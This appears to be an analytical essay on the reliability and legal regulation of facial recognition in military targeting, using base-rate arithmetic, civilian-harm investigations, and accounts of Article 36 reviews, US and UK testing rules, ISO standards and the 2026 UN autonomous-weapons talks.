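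Amnesty International had already blamed civilian deaths on the wider mandate for strikes. The Intercept's *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks* (2019) describes one of Amnesty's cases, a strike on 12 November 2017 that killed three civilian men who had gone to irrigate farmland. This was before the reported arrival of Maven, so the looser rules could evidently lead to civilian deaths without Maven.

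The records also have weaknesses. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since the campaign began in 2007, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair. The Maven comparison has a higher minimum, 104 deaths, for only four years, so it probably includes less certain allegations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019, and a change in who keeps the records can affect how many incidents are counted.

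It can also be hard to tell who carried out a strike. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that trackers who use broad criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. Narrow criteria may lead them to miss American strikes, because the United States has a history of presenting its covert strikes as someone else's.

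Palantir, the company that makes the Maven Smart System, told the investigators that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no Pentagon reply. To test either side's claim, researchers would have to compare strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and in similar places. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept accepts that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is sound, but the figures do not show that it increased harm.

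### Why false matches in war rarely come to light

To discover that a false match caused a death, an investigator has to learn who died, find out that the attackers relied on a match, and compare the images again, and any of these steps can fail.

Identifying the dead may take years. On 1 April 2018, a US strike near El Buur, in central Somalia, killed a woman and a child. The next day, US Africa Command said it had killed five "terrorists" and assessed that no civilians had died. It admitted the two deaths a year later, according to The Intercept (2019). An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center (2023) found that the attackers had mistaken the woman and child for an adult man and never knew how many people they had killed. The Pentagon doubted that anyone would ever learn the victims' names, but reporters spoke to seven of their relatives in Mogadishu.

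An army may also receive reports of civilian deaths without accepting them. Africa Command tracked seven reports from the first half of 2019, which alleged that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The Intercept (2020) found from the command's own documents that it acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia that year. Some of those reports may have been wrong, but investigators who conclude that no civilian died will not go on to ask why the attackers chose that target.

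Even when a military admits killing a civilian, it may remain unclear whether software helped choose the target. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military acknowledged killing him unintentionally and sent his family a condolence letter. A senior official had said that machine learning helped identify the more than 85 targets struck that night. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the strike that killed al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the official had described. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

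Al-Rawi was a bystander, so this was not a case of mistaken identity. But an army that cannot tell whether it used AI in a strike will not be able to recover the image, score and threshold behind a face match. If a drone has no link to its operators, there may be no image to recover. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when jamming cuts that link, nobody can verify what the drone detected or targeted, even afterwards.

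The mistakes that become public are therefore mostly ones that people survived. Abu Toha could describe his detention, and foreign journalists would listen to him because he was a published poet. If the match had led to a missile strike instead, the army might have recorded the death of a militant. The real target might later have appeared alive, but the error could then have emerged only if someone had reopened the case.

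Suppose that one in five wrongful deaths leads to an inquiry that identifies the victim, and that one in five of those inquiries examines the software. Only one in 25 fatal false matches would then come to light. These proportions are invented, but if the real ones are similarly low, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened.

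## From an error rate to the chance of attacking the wrong person

A false alarm rate of 1% means that a system wrongly matches 1% of the people it checks who are not on the watchlist. It does not mean that a match is 99% certain, as a commander might conclude. No army has published the share of its matches that are wrong, but analysts can calculate it from test results and an estimate of how many of the people in view are on the watchlist.

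### Ten listed people in a crowd of 10,000

The calculation needs three numbers: the base rate b (the share of people in view who are on the watchlist), the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f. Out of everyone it checks, the system correctly flags a share (1 − m)b and wrongly flags a share f(1 − b). The chance that a match is correct is therefore

(1 − m)b / ((1 − m)b + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to surveillance systems in general.

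Suppose a drone scans 10,000 people, of whom 10 are on its watchlist, and performs as FarSight did in its developers' long-range test when faces were visible, missing 44.9% of listed people at a false alarm rate of 1%. On average, the drone would find 5.5 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 9,990. About 5% of its matches would be correct, so an attacker who fired at every match would hit about 18 wrong people for each person on the watchlist.

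Finding more of the listed people would barely raise the share of matches that are correct. If the system missed nobody, 10 of 110 matches would be correct, or 9%. False alarms matter much more because the crowd contains 999 strangers for every listed person. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that police cameras at close range miss 11% of listed people and raise one false alarm for every 5,700 strangers. At those rates, the same crowd would produce about nine correct matches and two false ones, and 84% of matches would be correct.

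At FarSight's rates, a listed person is about 55 times as likely as a stranger to set off a match (55.1% against 1%), so a match multiplies the odds that the person is listed by about 55. Whether that is enough depends on the odds before the match. The table shows the chance that a match is correct, with misses held at 44.9%.

| Base rate | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
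| 0.1% (10 in 10,000) | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 86% | 38% |
| 50% | 98% | 85% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98% |

Courts face the same problem with software that predicts violent crime. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines a risk score in which being flagged multiplies a defendant's odds of violent offending by 4.3. If 17.3% of defendants go on to offend violently, 47% of those flagged do so, just short of "more likely than not". If only 2% of defendants do, the share of those flagged who do so falls to 8%.

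### A named man at a known house

Now suppose that intelligence has led a drone to a house, and the crew thinks there is a 50% chance that the man in the doorway is the commander they are looking for. With that base rate, a match from the same algorithm raises the chance to about 98%, even though 95% of its matches in the crowd were wrong.

The crew could do better still, because it only needs to compare the person with the commander's file. In that kind of one-to-one test, FarSight missed 16.9% of true matches and had a false match rate of 0.1%. At those rates, a match would raise the probability that the person is the commander from 50% to 99.9%.

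The even odds have to apply to the man in the picture. If there is a 50% chance that the commander is among six men leaving the house, the chance for each man is one in twelve, and a match at FarSight's search rates raises the matched man's chance to about 83%. The crew must also avoid counting evidence twice. If analysts put the odds at even because the commander's phone was in the house, the crew cannot also count the phone as confirmation of the match.

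### When the other man is his brother

The 98% figure is too favourable because it holds only if anyone else in the doorway would be no more likely to produce a false match than the volunteers in FarSight's test. The people near a target are often men of similar age and origin, and some are his relatives. NIST found that such similarities can cause false matches even in pristine images.

If a man is as likely as not to be the target before a match, and the false alarm rate is ten times higher for relatives, the chance that he is the wrong man after a match rises from about 2% to 15%. The tenfold increase is an assumption, since Liu and colleagues give no separate rate for relatives. It is plausible because NIST has measured gaps of about that size between unrelated young men of different nationalities.

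A brother could be much harder to tell apart from the target. If the software matched him half the time, a match would leave the crew at 52%, hardly better than before. Unrelated look-alikes can also produce false matches. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which four leading recognition tools accepted them at very high rates.

A one-to-one comparison at a strict threshold can better tolerate the extra false matches that family resemblance may cause. If resemblance raised FarSight's false match rate from 0.1% to 1%, a match would still raise a 50% chance that the man is the commander to almost 99%. The crew should therefore compare the man with one file at a strict threshold, and find out beforehand whether the commander has brothers.

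### How low the false alarm rate would have to be

The formula can be turned round to find the false alarm rate that would give a chosen level of confidence, P:

f = (1 − m)b(1 − P) / (P(1 − b))

The law sets no number for P, so I use 95% as an illustration. At the house, with even odds and FarSight's miss rate, f could then be as high as 2.9%. An f of 1% is within that limit, but the 10% assumed for people who resemble the target is not.

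In the crowd, f would have to be about 1 in 34,500, more than 300 times lower than the rate in FarSight's test. If the software searched a watchlist of 880 people one entry at a time, each comparison would need a false match rate of about 1 in 30 million. London's street cameras wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 300,000 at close range, so very low rates are possible with good pictures.

The figure of 1 in 34,500 also assumes a constant miss rate, but the stricter threshold would raise it. To keep the 95%, f would have to fall to about 1 in 95,000 if the miss rate rose to 80%, and to about 1 in 190,000 if it rose to 90%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* finds a similar effect in a model of systems that flag people for matching several attributes. Requiring more matching attributes quickly reduces false positives, but beyond a certain point it also reduces true positives,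 and the share of flags that are correct may stop improving.

Lowering the false match rate makes the software miss more correct matches, and how many more depends on the images. *BioBind* (2026), a study of software that stops people enrolling twice in an identity system, tested faces that were partly covered, showed different expressions or were turned by up to 30 degrees. Cutting the false match rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 raised misses only from 1.8% to 4.6%. But when people turned their heads by 90 degrees, the software missed 46% of them even at 1 in 10,000. A drone's pictures are closer to these, so FarSight could lose most of its remaining correct matches before it reached a false match rate of 1 in 34,500.

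### Why a second look adds less than it seems to

A crew might try to reduce false alarms by looking again. If the result of each look did not depend on the others, only three of the ten listed people and one of the 9,990 strangers would match twice, so 75% of the double matches would be correct. Requiring three matches in a row would raise this to 99%.

But the looks are not independent, because the cause of a false match often persists. A stranger whose features resemble the target's will still have them in the next frame. Suppose half of the 100 wrongly flagged strangers match again, along with five of the listed people. Then only 5 of the 55 double matches are correct, or 9%. The proportion of repeat errors is invented, but it shows how quickly the benefit of a second look disappears.

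Some people are persistently easy to mistake for others. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) describes a classification that includes "doves", who are easy to recognise and hard to confuse with anyone else, and "worms", who are hard to recognise and easy to confuse. An average error rate does not show these differences, and a "worm" who resembles someone on the watchlist may trigger a false match on one drone after another. A second look can still help when it changes something that could have caused the error, such as the angle or the light, but the crew cannot multiply the two error rates to get the chance that both looks are wrong.

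Repeated looks can even increase false alarms if the system reports a match whenever any one look passes the threshold. Over 20 independent looks, a false alarm rate of 1% per look would grow to 18%, or about 1,800 people in the crowd. If errors were correlated across looks, the number would be lower because many of the later errors would fall on the same strangers.

A second algorithm can help more than a second picture. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) ran two programs on 138,190 comparisons between different children's irises. One wrongly accepted 85 pairs and the other 97, but both accepted only three of the same pairs. Requiring both to accept a pair would therefore have removed more than 96% of either program's false matches. Still, if the errors had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 0.06 pairs, about a fiftieth of the observed number. The three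 shared errors came from images of reasonable to good quality. The errors of two face recognition programs might overlap more or less than this, particularly if their developers trained them on similar photographs.

Evidence of a different kind is better still. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, gives the example of an analyst who responds to a blurry image by asking for electronic intelligence from the same place. In the crowd, suppose an intercepted signal is 20 times as likely if the person flagged is the one sought than if they are not, and its errors are unrelated to what people's faces look like. The signal would raise the chance that the person flagged is the one sought from 5% to 52%, which is a large improvement but still little better than even odds.

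### Multiplying by the chance that the record is right

The chance that a match is correct still has to be multiplied by the chance that the file is right about the man. If the second chance is 90%, the 98% at the house falls to 88%, the 85% to 76%, and the 5% in the crowd to a little less than 5%.

If wrongly listed civilians passed cameras more often than fighters in hiding did, and so made up a quarter of correct matches, the 98% would fall to 74%.

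These figures are too low because they are calculated as if everyone the system wrongly matches is a civilian, when a man standing beside a commander may be another fighter. If three in ten of the men wrongly matched at the house were fighters, the 76% would become 81%. An attacker would need evidence about the people in that house before relying on this adjustment.

Errors in records have caused deaths without any biometrics, even when the bombs hit the buildings that planners had chosen. In 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew, using an outdated map, believed the building was a Yugoslav supply directorate. In March 2017, strikes on four supposed Islamic State sites in Tabqa, Syria, killed at least 10 civilians. According to Azmat Khan's investigation for the New York Times, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, the case against each of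 two buildings rested on a single report that was months old.

### Setting the results against the legal standards

Lawyers disagree about how certain an attacker must be, and few attach numbers to their answers. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) proposes a preponderance of the evidence, or more likely than not. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, the legal scholar Adil Haque would require at least a clear preponderance of reliable evidence, and more when a mistake would do greater harm. Haque reports that the Netherlands and Spain forbid an attack if there is any doubt, while France and the United Kingdom forbid it only if the doubt is substantial and holding fire would not endanger their troops or military position. The table applies these views to the matches above, assuming the record is right 90% of the time.

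| Standard | Match in the crowd (about 5%) | Match at the house (76% to 88%) |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Fails | Passes |
| Clear preponderance of reliable evidence | Fails | Probably passes |
| No substantial doubt | Fails | Open to dispute |
| Certainty that varies with the situation | Fails on any reasonable reading | Depends on urgency and the target's importance |
| Near certainty, or no doubt at all | Fails | Fails |

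The crowd match gives an analyst a reason to investigate, but under none of these views would it justify an attack by itself.

The house is harder to judge, and much depends on whether the crew can wait. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Haque argues that, except in rare cases, a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* applies the ordinary legal test and reaches a similar result. Attacking with less than near certainty may be unreasonable if commanders have good intelligence, plenty of time and several chances to strike without risk to their own side. A planned strike on a named man at home often meets those conditions. A one-in-eight to one-in-four chance of killing a civilian would then be too high, even though the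 face match was 85% or 98% certain.

### Whether legal judgement can be reduced to probability

Many military lawyers object to this kind of arithmetic. Schmitt and Schauss, who reject any fixed threshold, argue that the acceptable uncertainty rises with the value of the target. They express the idea as a formula, which they intend only as a guide to thinking:

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

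In the formula, V(effect) is the value of what the attack is meant to achieve, and P(effect) is the chance of achieving it. V(harm) and P(harm) are the corresponding figures for harming a civilian by mistake. A higher chance of misidentification lowers P(effect) and raises P(harm). The formula comes with a warning against applying it mechanically, since nobody can put an exact number on the value of an attack.

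The crowd example justifies their caution. If killing the target would certainly have the desired effect, and the missile is equally likely to kill whoever it hits, the formula permits attacking someone with a 5% chance of being the target whenever the target's value is more than about 20 times the value placed on a civilian's life. Haque's main objection to balancing is that it would allow soldiers to kill people who are almost certainly civilians. Requiring a minimum level of belief that the person is a lawful target avoids this result, and Schmitt seems to accept such a requirement. In an essay for Articles of War, he recalls urging the Pentagon in 2016 to presume civilian status wherever an officer is "not fairly confident that the person is a lawful target".

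A percentage cannot settle whether an attack is lawful, because the inputs are uncertain and the base rate may be little more than an analyst's impression. Haque adds that evidence must be weighty enough to justify forming a belief at all, so a precise-looking 80% based on guesses would not be enough. The calculation can still show that a belief is unreasonable, as when an officer makes an arithmetic mistake and concludes that a match in the crowd is 99% certain.

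Legal reasoning about evidence already follows the same logic. In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed two homes in Mosul, killing four members of the Razzo family. Planners had watched 95 minutes of drone video and treated unarmed men opening a gate as a sign of a guarded military site. Haque argues in Just Security that evidence equally consistent with civilian and military use brings an attacker no closer to verifying the target, which in the terms used above means that it multiplies the odds by one.

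When the base rate is uncertain, analysts can calculate the result for a range of values. Suppose they can say only that the chance of having the right man is between 20% and 80%. A match with a 1% false alarm rate raises that chance to between 93% and 99.5%. If the man might instead be a relative of the target, with a 10% false alarm rate, a match raises it to between 58% and 96%. In the second case, the result depends largely on the analysts' initial guess, so the crew needs more information before it can rely on the match.

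### Whether soldiers make fewer mistakes

Another objection is that a system's errors should be compared with human errors. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand distinction and hold the weapons to a stricter standard than the law sets. To test whether a system would reduce mistaken killings, an army would need to know how often its existing methods select the wrong person.

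The best available data, presented in *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), come from more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, which Khan obtained through a lawsuit. The paper reports that misidentification was involved in only 4% of the cases the military considered credible, but at the casualty sites the New York Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries. Misidentification was as common in strikes planned long in advance as in urgent ones.

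These are shares of incidents that harmed civilians, so they do not give an error rate per strike. Haque also cites an investigation by Khan and Anand Gopal of over 100 coalition strikes in northern Iraq, which found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Multiplying one in five by 17% gives a rough estimate that one strike in 30 harmed civilians through misidentification. Using the official figures for both gives about one in 4,000. Neither estimate is reliable, because the samples cover different places and periods and many of the targets were buildings. The estimates also differ about a hundredfold, so the human error rate is still poorly known.

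The official figure is almost certainly too low. Military investigators visited the site in one of the 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. According to The Intercept (2020), an unpublished Pentagon study of strikes in Afghanistan found that in 90% of the cases it analysed, the first assessment from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later discovered. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague warned in 2018 that with few troops on the ground, the military would systematically undercount misidentifications in particular.

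Even a reliable human error rate would not be enough for the comparison, because a biometric attack also depends on people to compile the watchlist and estimate the odds. An army would have to compare the same kind of attack with and without the match. Suppose it plans 100 strikes on named men, each with a 50% chance of having the right man. Without a match, 50 strikes would hit the wrong man. If the crews fire only after a match, they would hit about 28 of the right men and at most one wrong man, or about five wrong men if those are relatives of the targets, with a 10% false alarm rate. Requiring a match would prevent at least 45 wrongful attacks but let 22 targets go. If the army instead used the same software to pick targets out of the crowd of 10,000, it would attack about 100 people whom no one had planned to strike.

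## The reviews, testing rules and treaty proposals that apply now

Before deploying a biometric targeting system, a state should know how often it will select the wrong person. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of new weapons, and the United States and Britain have their own testing rules. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy rate, and software that only recommends targets may not be subject to the legal review.

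### Article 36 and how many states follow it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds parties to the Protocol, which include Britain, France and Russia but not the United States or Israel. The Red Cross study does not list weapons reviews among the rules of customary law. The United States has nevertheless reviewed its weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy.

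The duty to review a weapon begins at the study stage, while designers can still change the system. A state that buys a finished drone must do its own review, because the seller's government may have different treaty obligations or may never have reviewed the drone.

Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate. A drone that attacks on a face match might carry an ordinary explosive charge, so the hardest part of its review would be deciding whether the software can direct the charge at a lawful target. Reviewers consider the weapon's expected use and need not foresee every misuse. They can also approve it for only some uses.

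Article 36 does not specify what testing a review requires, and states do not have to publish their reviews. The Red Cross and academic researchers have long counted fewer than 20 states known to conduct reviews systematically. Others may do so privately, but outsiders cannot check. Britain has published a guide to its review process, but not its reviews.

With recognition software, it can be hard to tell when a weapon is new. An update may replace the neural network and change every similarity score, although the drone looks the same. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, sensibly proposes that states review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. British police chiefs lowered the match threshold on their recognition software. The same change in a weapon would require a new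 review under this test, because it can multiply false matches without any change to the code.

### Whether recognition software is a means of warfare

Means of warfare are weapons and the systems used to deliver them, while methods are ways of using them. Zwanenburg thinks a biometric system is generally not a means of warfare unless it is built into a weapon. On this view, Article 36 covers a drone that attacks on a face match but not the face recognition software at Gaza's checkpoints.

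This avoids a legal review of every camera and database an army owns, but it makes the duty to review depend on where the software runs. A state must review an algorithm that runs on a drone and triggers its warhead, but not the same algorithm when it runs on a server and sends matches to an officer who approves each one in 20 seconds, although a wrongly matched person is hardly safer in the second case.

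Choosing targets by face match is arguably a method of warfare, even if the software is not a means of warfare. This reading fits the purpose of Article 36, which is to find out, before anyone uses a new way of fighting, whether it would break the law. States have not agreed on this reading.

The UN expert group may have unintentionally widened the duty to review weapons under Article 36 when it defined lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its final report, from September 2026, applies the term to any weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same, but in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that it could cover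 sensors and software merely because they can feed information to an autonomous weapon, and that states might then have to review them.

Even on Sari's reading, the description would not cover software that sends names to a human who then orders an ordinary air strike. Armies already use such software on a large scale. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, says the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds, though many analysts may have been working at once.

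Distinction and precautions apply to each attack however the attacker found the target, so the gap is in review before use. Zwanenburg finds that legal requirements, including human rights and data protection law, apply to a biometric system from its design to its use in the field. But these general duties do not require anyone to examine the software at a fixed point and record a decision.

The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, wants new rules to stop AI from being the primary basis for life and death decisions. The group would require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause, and would give people a right to keep their personal data out of such systems. That right would be difficult to apply in a war, because an army is unlikely to ask suspected fighters for consent to use their data. Disclosure is more practical, because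 a state could report how many recommended targets it attacked and how many civilians died without revealing how it found the targets.

### The American and British testing rules

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing to show that a system will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Developers must test the software again after changing it. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need.

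The requirement to test against countermeasures is hard to meet for face recognition. The published long-range tests could not meet it because their volunteers had no reason to hide.

The directive sets no accuracy figure and does not require error rates by sex, age or origin. It does require weapons that use AI to follow the department's ethical principles, which call for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. A developer could take such steps, for instance by adding more varied training photographs, without measuring whether false matches still differed between groups.

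Some biometric weapons might also avoid the senior review. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. A drone carrying one commander's photograph could fit either definition, because its operator has chosen the commander but the software decides which person in view is him. If officials called the drone semi-autonomous, it would normally need no senior approval. The UN draft avoids this problem because under it a weapon can count as autonomous even if a human sets the parameters of the target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a wider disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

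In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting. The new version had not appeared by late September. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests to 46 people, about half its previous size. With fewer independent testers, the department has to rely more on results from the programmes seeking approval for their weapons.

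Britain's policy on dependable AI in defence, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), dates from November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including software that only recommends targets. Project teams must assess ethical risks, look for bias and show that a system is reliable enough for its purpose, and a named senior officer is responsible for compliance. Each project decides what level of performance it requires. The policy sets no accuracy figure for recognising people and does not require separate results for demographic groups.

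Britain's targeting plans will test this policy. Its 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The sensor that finds a target, the software that checks it and the weapon that strikes it may change from one attack to the next. Sari therefore thinks it is hard to say in advance which parts belong to an autonomous weapon. Testing any single part would not show how often the whole network selects the wrong person.

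In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control in the British plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Britain has acknowledged only one civilian death from its years of air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. If the ministry does not find out whom its attacks kill, it cannot tell whether a system makes more errors in use than it did in tests.

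### What the biometric standards measure

Engineers already have agreed methods for measuring these errors. ISO/IEC 19795-1, an international standard last revised in 2021, covers the testing of any biometric system. It requires testers to report false matches, misses, and how often the system failed to enrol someone or capture a usable image. They must also describe the volunteers and test conditions and give the uncertainty of the results. If an army tested a drone on 100 people and left out 30 whose faces were too blurred, its report would have to include those failures.

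ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, covers differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. Testers explain how they assigned people to groups and report each group's error rates separately. They can also summarise the differences in a single figure, as NIST does by dividing the worst group's rate by the average.

Neither standard sets a pass mark, because the acceptable error rate depends on how people use the system and on the base rate, which a general standard cannot specify in advance. When a manufacturer says it tested a product to ISO/IEC 19795, it is therefore describing the test method, not the result. A system that missed 80% of the people on its watchlist could comply fully if the testers reported this properly.

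Other bodies can set pass marks for particular uses. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies biometric sensors for phones and computers only if they wrongly accept fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts by people other than the user. A defence ministry could set error limits for a particular kind of attack and use the ISO methods to test whether a system meets them, but no ministry has published any.

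The table compares the rules and standards with the UN draft of December 2025.

| Rule or standard | Force | Covers software that only recommends targets | Accuracy figure | Error rates by demographic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Binding on parties to the Protocol | Disputed | None | Not required |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Department policy | Only as part of a weapon system | None | Not required |
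| British JSP 936 | Ministry policy | Yes | None | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Voluntary | Yes, if biometric | None | Left to part 10 |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Voluntary | Yes, if biometric | None | Required |
| UN draft | Not binding | No | None | Not required |

Only the voluntary standard on demographic differences requires separate results for each group. A government could make the standard compulsory by writing it into a contract, without waiting for a treaty.

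### The UN text on reliability, testing and targets

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 its members asked the expert group to draft elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work.

The December 2025 draft would prohibit using such weapons if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires. Its provisions on testing are weaker because they are worded as recommendations. States "should" conduct legal reviews, test weapons with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", and take measures against automation bias and unintended bias, including bias in data sets.

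The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected that realistic simulations can indicate how a weapon will behave only if it is a simpler, deterministic one. The objection is partly valid for face recognition, but for a different reason. An algorithm may give the same score every time it compares the same two images, but a simulation has to reproduce the blur, the angles and the local population correctly. Testers cannot know whether it does without also filming real people.

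The draft says states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. It also says they should restrict these weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, would exclude people and so rule out a drone that identifies its target by face. But the provision is only a recommendation, and in August the ICRC (2026) was still asking for an explicit ban on targeting humans and for targets to be limited to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

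The draft did not require weapons to be reliable or predictable. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants at a January 2026 consultation complained that previously agreed language on this was missing. Such language evidently returned, because IANS reports that American and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" during nearly 15 hours of revisions on the last day of the September talks.

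Restoring the word "reliable" would not have guaranteed accuracy. Zwanenburg defines accuracy as how often a system's output is correct, and reliability as a lack of failures over time in specified conditions. Software that never crashes but always mistakes one brother for another could be reliable in this sense. A third quality, robustness, is the ability to perform as well in the field as in the laboratory. The tests from drones suggest that face recognition lacks robustness.

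Other deletions matter more for biometric targeting. The two delegations removed a requirement for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. That requirement might have covered some of the software that Article 36 may not. According to Human Rights Watch, whose criticisms IANS also reports, the final text dropped references to traceability and explainability. Traceability would help investigators establish whether a face match had contributed to a death. The text also no longer mentions design and development, the stages when a high false match rate is easiest to correct. It now refers to the law of armed conflict instead of international law generally, which leaves out the human rights rules that affect how an army collects facial data.

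The report still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch regretted what the text had lost but called it a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz identifies a remaining gap: once jamming cuts a drone's link to its operators, only what they did before launch can count as human control, and the report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

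The United States removed several safeguards from the UN text even though its own 2023 directive has similar ones, calling for predictable weapons and human judgement. One explanation is that a government can revise or waive its own directive, as the June order shows, but cannot change a treaty by itself.

### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's 128 members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's report. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

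Most states wanted a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 states favoured a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate one within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold.

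Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough. Turkey's delegate takes a similar position in a United Nations transcript, saying that the September text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, do not require constant human control of a weapon, and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. China has supported banning some autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it described the unacceptable ones as weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped after launch and kill indiscriminately. A drone that searched for one enrolled face and could be ordered to abort would probably fall outside that description.

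Løvold describes how the majority's proposal shrank. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. Delegates replaced the binding protocol with a "framework protocol", and then with an instrument containing both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still mentioned negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 both had been removed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

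The conference therefore agreed only that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This leaves biometric targeting under the existing rules, with no new duty to test. A treaty based on the experts' text would not have set an accuracy figure either, but it could have made human control of these weapons an explicit legal duty. Negotiators could also have added the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people.

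Supporters of a treaty can still negotiate one elsewhere. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the same convention had produced too little. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind them only if they joined it.

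## What a test would have to show

No published proposal describes a complete test for biometric targeting, but lawyers and engineers have suggested parts of one. Together, these parts make six steps: state the use, decide how much error is tolerable, calculate the sample size, test the whole chain, set operating limits and monitor the system in war. The sample sizes and most of the detail about faces are inferences from statistics and published error rates, and no law or manual yet requires them.

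### Step 1: State the use

In *Adapting a Human Rights-Based Framework to Inform Militaries' Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Processes*, Murray (2024) proposes that armed forces first identify what they expect to gain from an AI tool, the circumstances in which they intend to use it, and the harm it might cause. They would then have to support the claimed benefit with evidence or a reasoned justification, and fully evaluate the potential harm.

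The circumstances matter because an algorithm can be good enough for one use but dangerous in another. NIST lists four ways that uses of face recognition differ: how many false positives the user can tolerate, whether a human will review the results, how likely the person sought is to be present, and how serious the consequences of an error would be.

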